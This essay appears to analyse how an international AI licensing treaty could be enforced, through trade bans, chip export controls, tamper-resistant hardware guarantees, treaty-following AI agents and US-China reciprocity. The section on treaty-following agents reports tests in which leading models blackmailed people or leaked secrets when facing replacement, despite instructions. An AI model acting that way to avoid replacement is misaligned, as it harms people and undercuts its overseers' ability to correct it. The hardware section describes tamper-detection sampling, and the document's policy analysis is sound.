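Suppose the United States joins the International AI Organization and passes the licensing law. Larkspur, an invented American developer, then trains a model with 10²⁶ operations without a licence, and the president orders the regulator to take no action against the company. The organization's auditors find no licence for the model and get no satisfactory explanation, so they withdraw the country's certificate.

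The EU, Japan and the other members must now ban products that contain American AI. The ban covers every American developer, including those with licences, because the certificate belongs to the country. European hospitals, banks and software companies lose many of the best models they use. The American government could retaliate with tariffs or restrict sales of chips and cloud computing. If China had joined, it would face a rival whose developers no longer needed licences, and it might leave the agreement.

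Governments could foresee all this, so they would probably delay the decision, accept a promise of reform or repeal the ban. Automatic penalties make it harder to overlook a breach by a small country, but repealing a ban on American AI might do their countries much less harm than applying it. Trager and colleagues concede that a key state's departure could set off a cascade that weakened or ended the stronger version of their scheme.

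A narrower penalty would be more believable. Members could ban only Larkspur's model, just as regulators grounded only the 737 MAX. European customers could switch to a licensed American rival, and that rival would have a reason to support the ban.

The value of the members' combined market would still limit what they could demand, as it does for the EU. Larkspur would probably apply for a licence if it only had to pay for some safety tests. If the regulator was likely to refuse the licence, Larkspur would do better to keep the model and its American sales. The American government would lose even less than Larkspur, and it might value the model for reasons other than revenue.

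### Denying chips

Governments could also refuse to sell chips to a state that broke the agreement. Groups of supplier countries already restrict exports that could help a state make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Their members tell one another which sales they have refused, so that a buyer cannot simply go to another supplier. The suppliers do not need the target state's consent or a court's permission.

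The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan later restricted exports of chip-making equipment. The restrictions made computing power scarcer for Chinese developers. But some chips reached China through intermediaries, developers learned to use weaker chips more efficiently, and the Chinese government invested more in domestic production. Chinese developers still ranked second only to American ones in 2025.

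These restrictions also did not punish China for breaking an AI agreement, because it had not joined one. If a state already cannot buy the chips, it has no access to lose by cheating. To use chips for enforcement, suppliers would have to sell them to China while it complied and stop if it cheated. The American government might dislike that bargain, because China would keep the chips it had already bought.

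Withholding chips and chipmaking equipment would be much less effective against the United States. Nvidia is American, and Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, depends on American weapons for its defence. The Dutch government could in theory stop ASML from supplying equipment to American factories, but the Netherlands also relies on the United States for its security.

### Limits built into hardware

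Another approach is to make the agreement difficult to breach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that would accompany each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could prove to inspectors what the chip had been doing, or block computations that broke an agreed rule. Commercial security chips already stop many phones and servers from running unapproved software, but their designers did not expect a determined state to attack them.

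The United States and China would each worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. This fear has a basis, since many cryptographers suspect the US National Security Agency of planting one in an encryption standard. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors on each chip, one from each side, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. They think the extra expense would be tolerable, perhaps raising the cost of the security measures from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent.

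Inspectors would also have to watch the factories, and could examine about one finished device in a thousand. If a manufacturer had secretly altered *n* devices, the chance of examining at least one of them would be:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance is about 63 percent for 1,000 altered devices and about 10 percent for 100. An illegal training run would normally need many altered chips, but someone who only wanted to copy a finished model out of a protected data centre might need just one.

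Suppose the United States and China agree that new AI chips will run large training jobs only with a licence signed by both countries' regulators. A Chinese state laboratory then plans a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and the American regulator refuses to sign. The Chinese government tells the laboratory to go ahead.

The new chips block the run. The laboratory could try to break open thousands of them without triggering the mechanism that disables them. The government could build a factory for unrestricted chips, but foreign intelligence agencies might notice. It would be easiest to use ordinary chips made before the agreement. With 10,000 of these, the laboratory would finish the run in about four months.

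Hardware limits would therefore do little until governments had registered or retired most of the older chips. After that, China would need much longer to breach the agreement, and the United States would not have to persuade other countries to give up valuable trade. The United States would still need to respond if it discovered an attempt, because Aarne and Petrie also rely on the threat of retaliation to deter tampering. The technology is probably several years away.

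### AI agents that obey treaties

Treaty limits could also be built into AI agents. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that follow their government's instructions except when an action would violate a chosen treaty. A government could then assure others that its agents would not attack their power grids, for example, without letting inspectors watch everything the agents did.

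The proposal responds to the new danger that a government's AI agents could break treaties more readily than its human officials. A human official may refuse an illegal order, leak it to a newspaper or fear prosecution. None of these restraints applies to an AI agent built only to serve its government. It might even break a treaty without an order, and other states could not tell whether anyone had given one. *Treaty-Following AI* cites research in which machine agents carried out requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

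Developers already train models to follow written principles, and the American company Scale AI has marketed a military model trained partly on the laws of war. But such training is unreliable. In tests the article describes, leading models blackmailed people or leaked secrets when they faced replacement, often despite direct instructions not to.

The article covers only agents that governments use, so its proposal would not directly apply to a company's training run. Governments could extend the idea by requiring developers to use treaty-following agents for their engineering work, and those agents would not start a large run without a licence. But a government or company that wanted to cheat could use a different agent. Others would have to inspect its computers to find out, so the proposal would still require some of the intrusive inspection it was supposed to avoid.

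### Reciprocity between the United States and China

The simplest way to enforce an agreement between two countries is for each to limit its own developers only as long as the other does. Neither needs a court or the support of other states. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty largely worked this way at first. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed more than 1,800 missiles and the United States more than 800, and inspectors from each side had checked the other.

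Suppose mutual restraint is worth $20 billion a year to each government, compared with an unrestrained race. A secret training run would bring a one-time gain of $60 billion before the other side discovered it and ended the agreement. A government that values future years as much as the present one would gain from cheating only if it expected the agreement to end in less than three years anyway.

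Reciprocity may fail if one training run could give a country a lead that its rival could never close. The gain might outweigh any number of years of cooperation, and the rival might have no effective way to retaliate. Chatham House writes that such a lead is the main aim of the competition between the two countries. Reciprocity is therefore more likely to hold if the limit is well below the level at which a model could be decisive, because a country would then gain little from a single breach. But a low limit is harder to verify.

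Chatham House doubts that the United States or China would accept an enforceable agreement at present. The United States can regulate its own companies and sees no reason to bind them internationally. China will not give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Chatham House expects serious cooperation only after a crisis makes the consequences of inaction more serious. The dialogue that the two countries announced in September 2026 is a sign of some interest, but they have not published any binding limits.

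### The case against a treaty

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that the United States should discuss AI safety with other countries but refuse any binding limit. McBride and Thierer regard the US lead in AI as vital to national security. They think authoritarian governments would cheat on a treaty or stay out of it, while the United States would obey it and lose its advantage. They point out that China declined to endorse even a non-binding text on military AI.

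They also doubt that anyone could check compliance. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and bulky equipment, whereas training AI is getting cheaper, and inspectors would need access to code and data that companies guard closely. Finally, people disagree about what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, even within one country. A treaty that relies on these terms could restrict speech that the US Constitution protects.

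The concern about vague wording is fair for broad declarations of principle. It applies less to a licensing rule based on the number of operations, although regulators would still need standards for granting a licence. The concern about verification is stronger, because cheaper training makes a small secret project more capable each year.

McBride and Thierer go too far when they claim that safety agreements will never bind illiberal nations. The Soviet government destroyed missiles under inspection, as a treaty required, though the United States says Russia later broke that treaty. The United States could also suspend its own limits if China cheated, so it would not have to keep obeying alone. McBride and Thierer's argument is most convincing against a treaty whose breaches the United States could not detect in time to catch up.

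Diplomats seldom know what terms could work when they begin negotiating, so supporters of a treaty can answer the objection that nobody knows them yet. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, the Soviet Union made a rival proposal, and both failed. But both governments wanted to avoid nuclear war, and they later agreed on narrower measures, banning most nuclear tests in 1963 and limiting some of their missiles in 1972. Governments also learn what each side will trade by negotiating. A government that rejects inspections today might accept them in return for chips or limits on its rival, so it is too early to say that the United States or China would never agree.

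Governments need a shared aim more than a complete draft. They began planning a pandemic treaty in 2021 without agreeing on what it should achieve, and the text they adopted in 2025 leaves each country in charge of its own health policy. AI negotiations could end the same way if the American government mainly wanted to keep its lead and the Chinese government mainly wanted chips. The slow pace of negotiation is another difficulty. Seventeen years passed between the first atomic proposals and the test ban, while AI developers release new models every few months.

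### Strict enforcement and participation

Severe penalties can keep states out of a treaty, including states that mean to comply. In 1998 governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court and gave its prosecutor power to open investigations without the Security Council's approval. Well over a hundred states joined, but the United States and China, which had voted against the treaty, did not.

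A state may fear that inspectors or political rivals will wrongly find it in breach. Suppose an AI treaty is worth $1.5 billion a year to a state that sees a 5 percent chance of a false finding each year. With a $10 billion penalty, the expected cost is $500 million a year and the state joins. Raising the penalty to $40 billion raises the expected cost to $2 billion a year, so the state stays out. But the $10 billion penalty would not deter another government that could gain $60 billion by cheating.

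More accurate verification would ease this conflict. If the chance of a false finding fell to 1 percent, the expected cost of the $40 billion penalty would be only $400 million a year, and the state would join. Independent judges and a right of appeal could help in the same way, provided that no single government could block appointments.

Negotiators could also start with mild penalties and strengthen them later. Trager and colleagues expect that a certification scheme would need more political will at the start if its trade bans were compulsory rather than optional. A scheme with optional bans might attract more countries, but it would be easier to ignore while developers were training the models that worried governments most.

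Penalties for staying out can push states to join despite their fears, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions may have done. Such penalties would have less effect on the United States and China, which have large home markets and many AI developers. Those two governments would probably have to agree in advance to penalties they might face.
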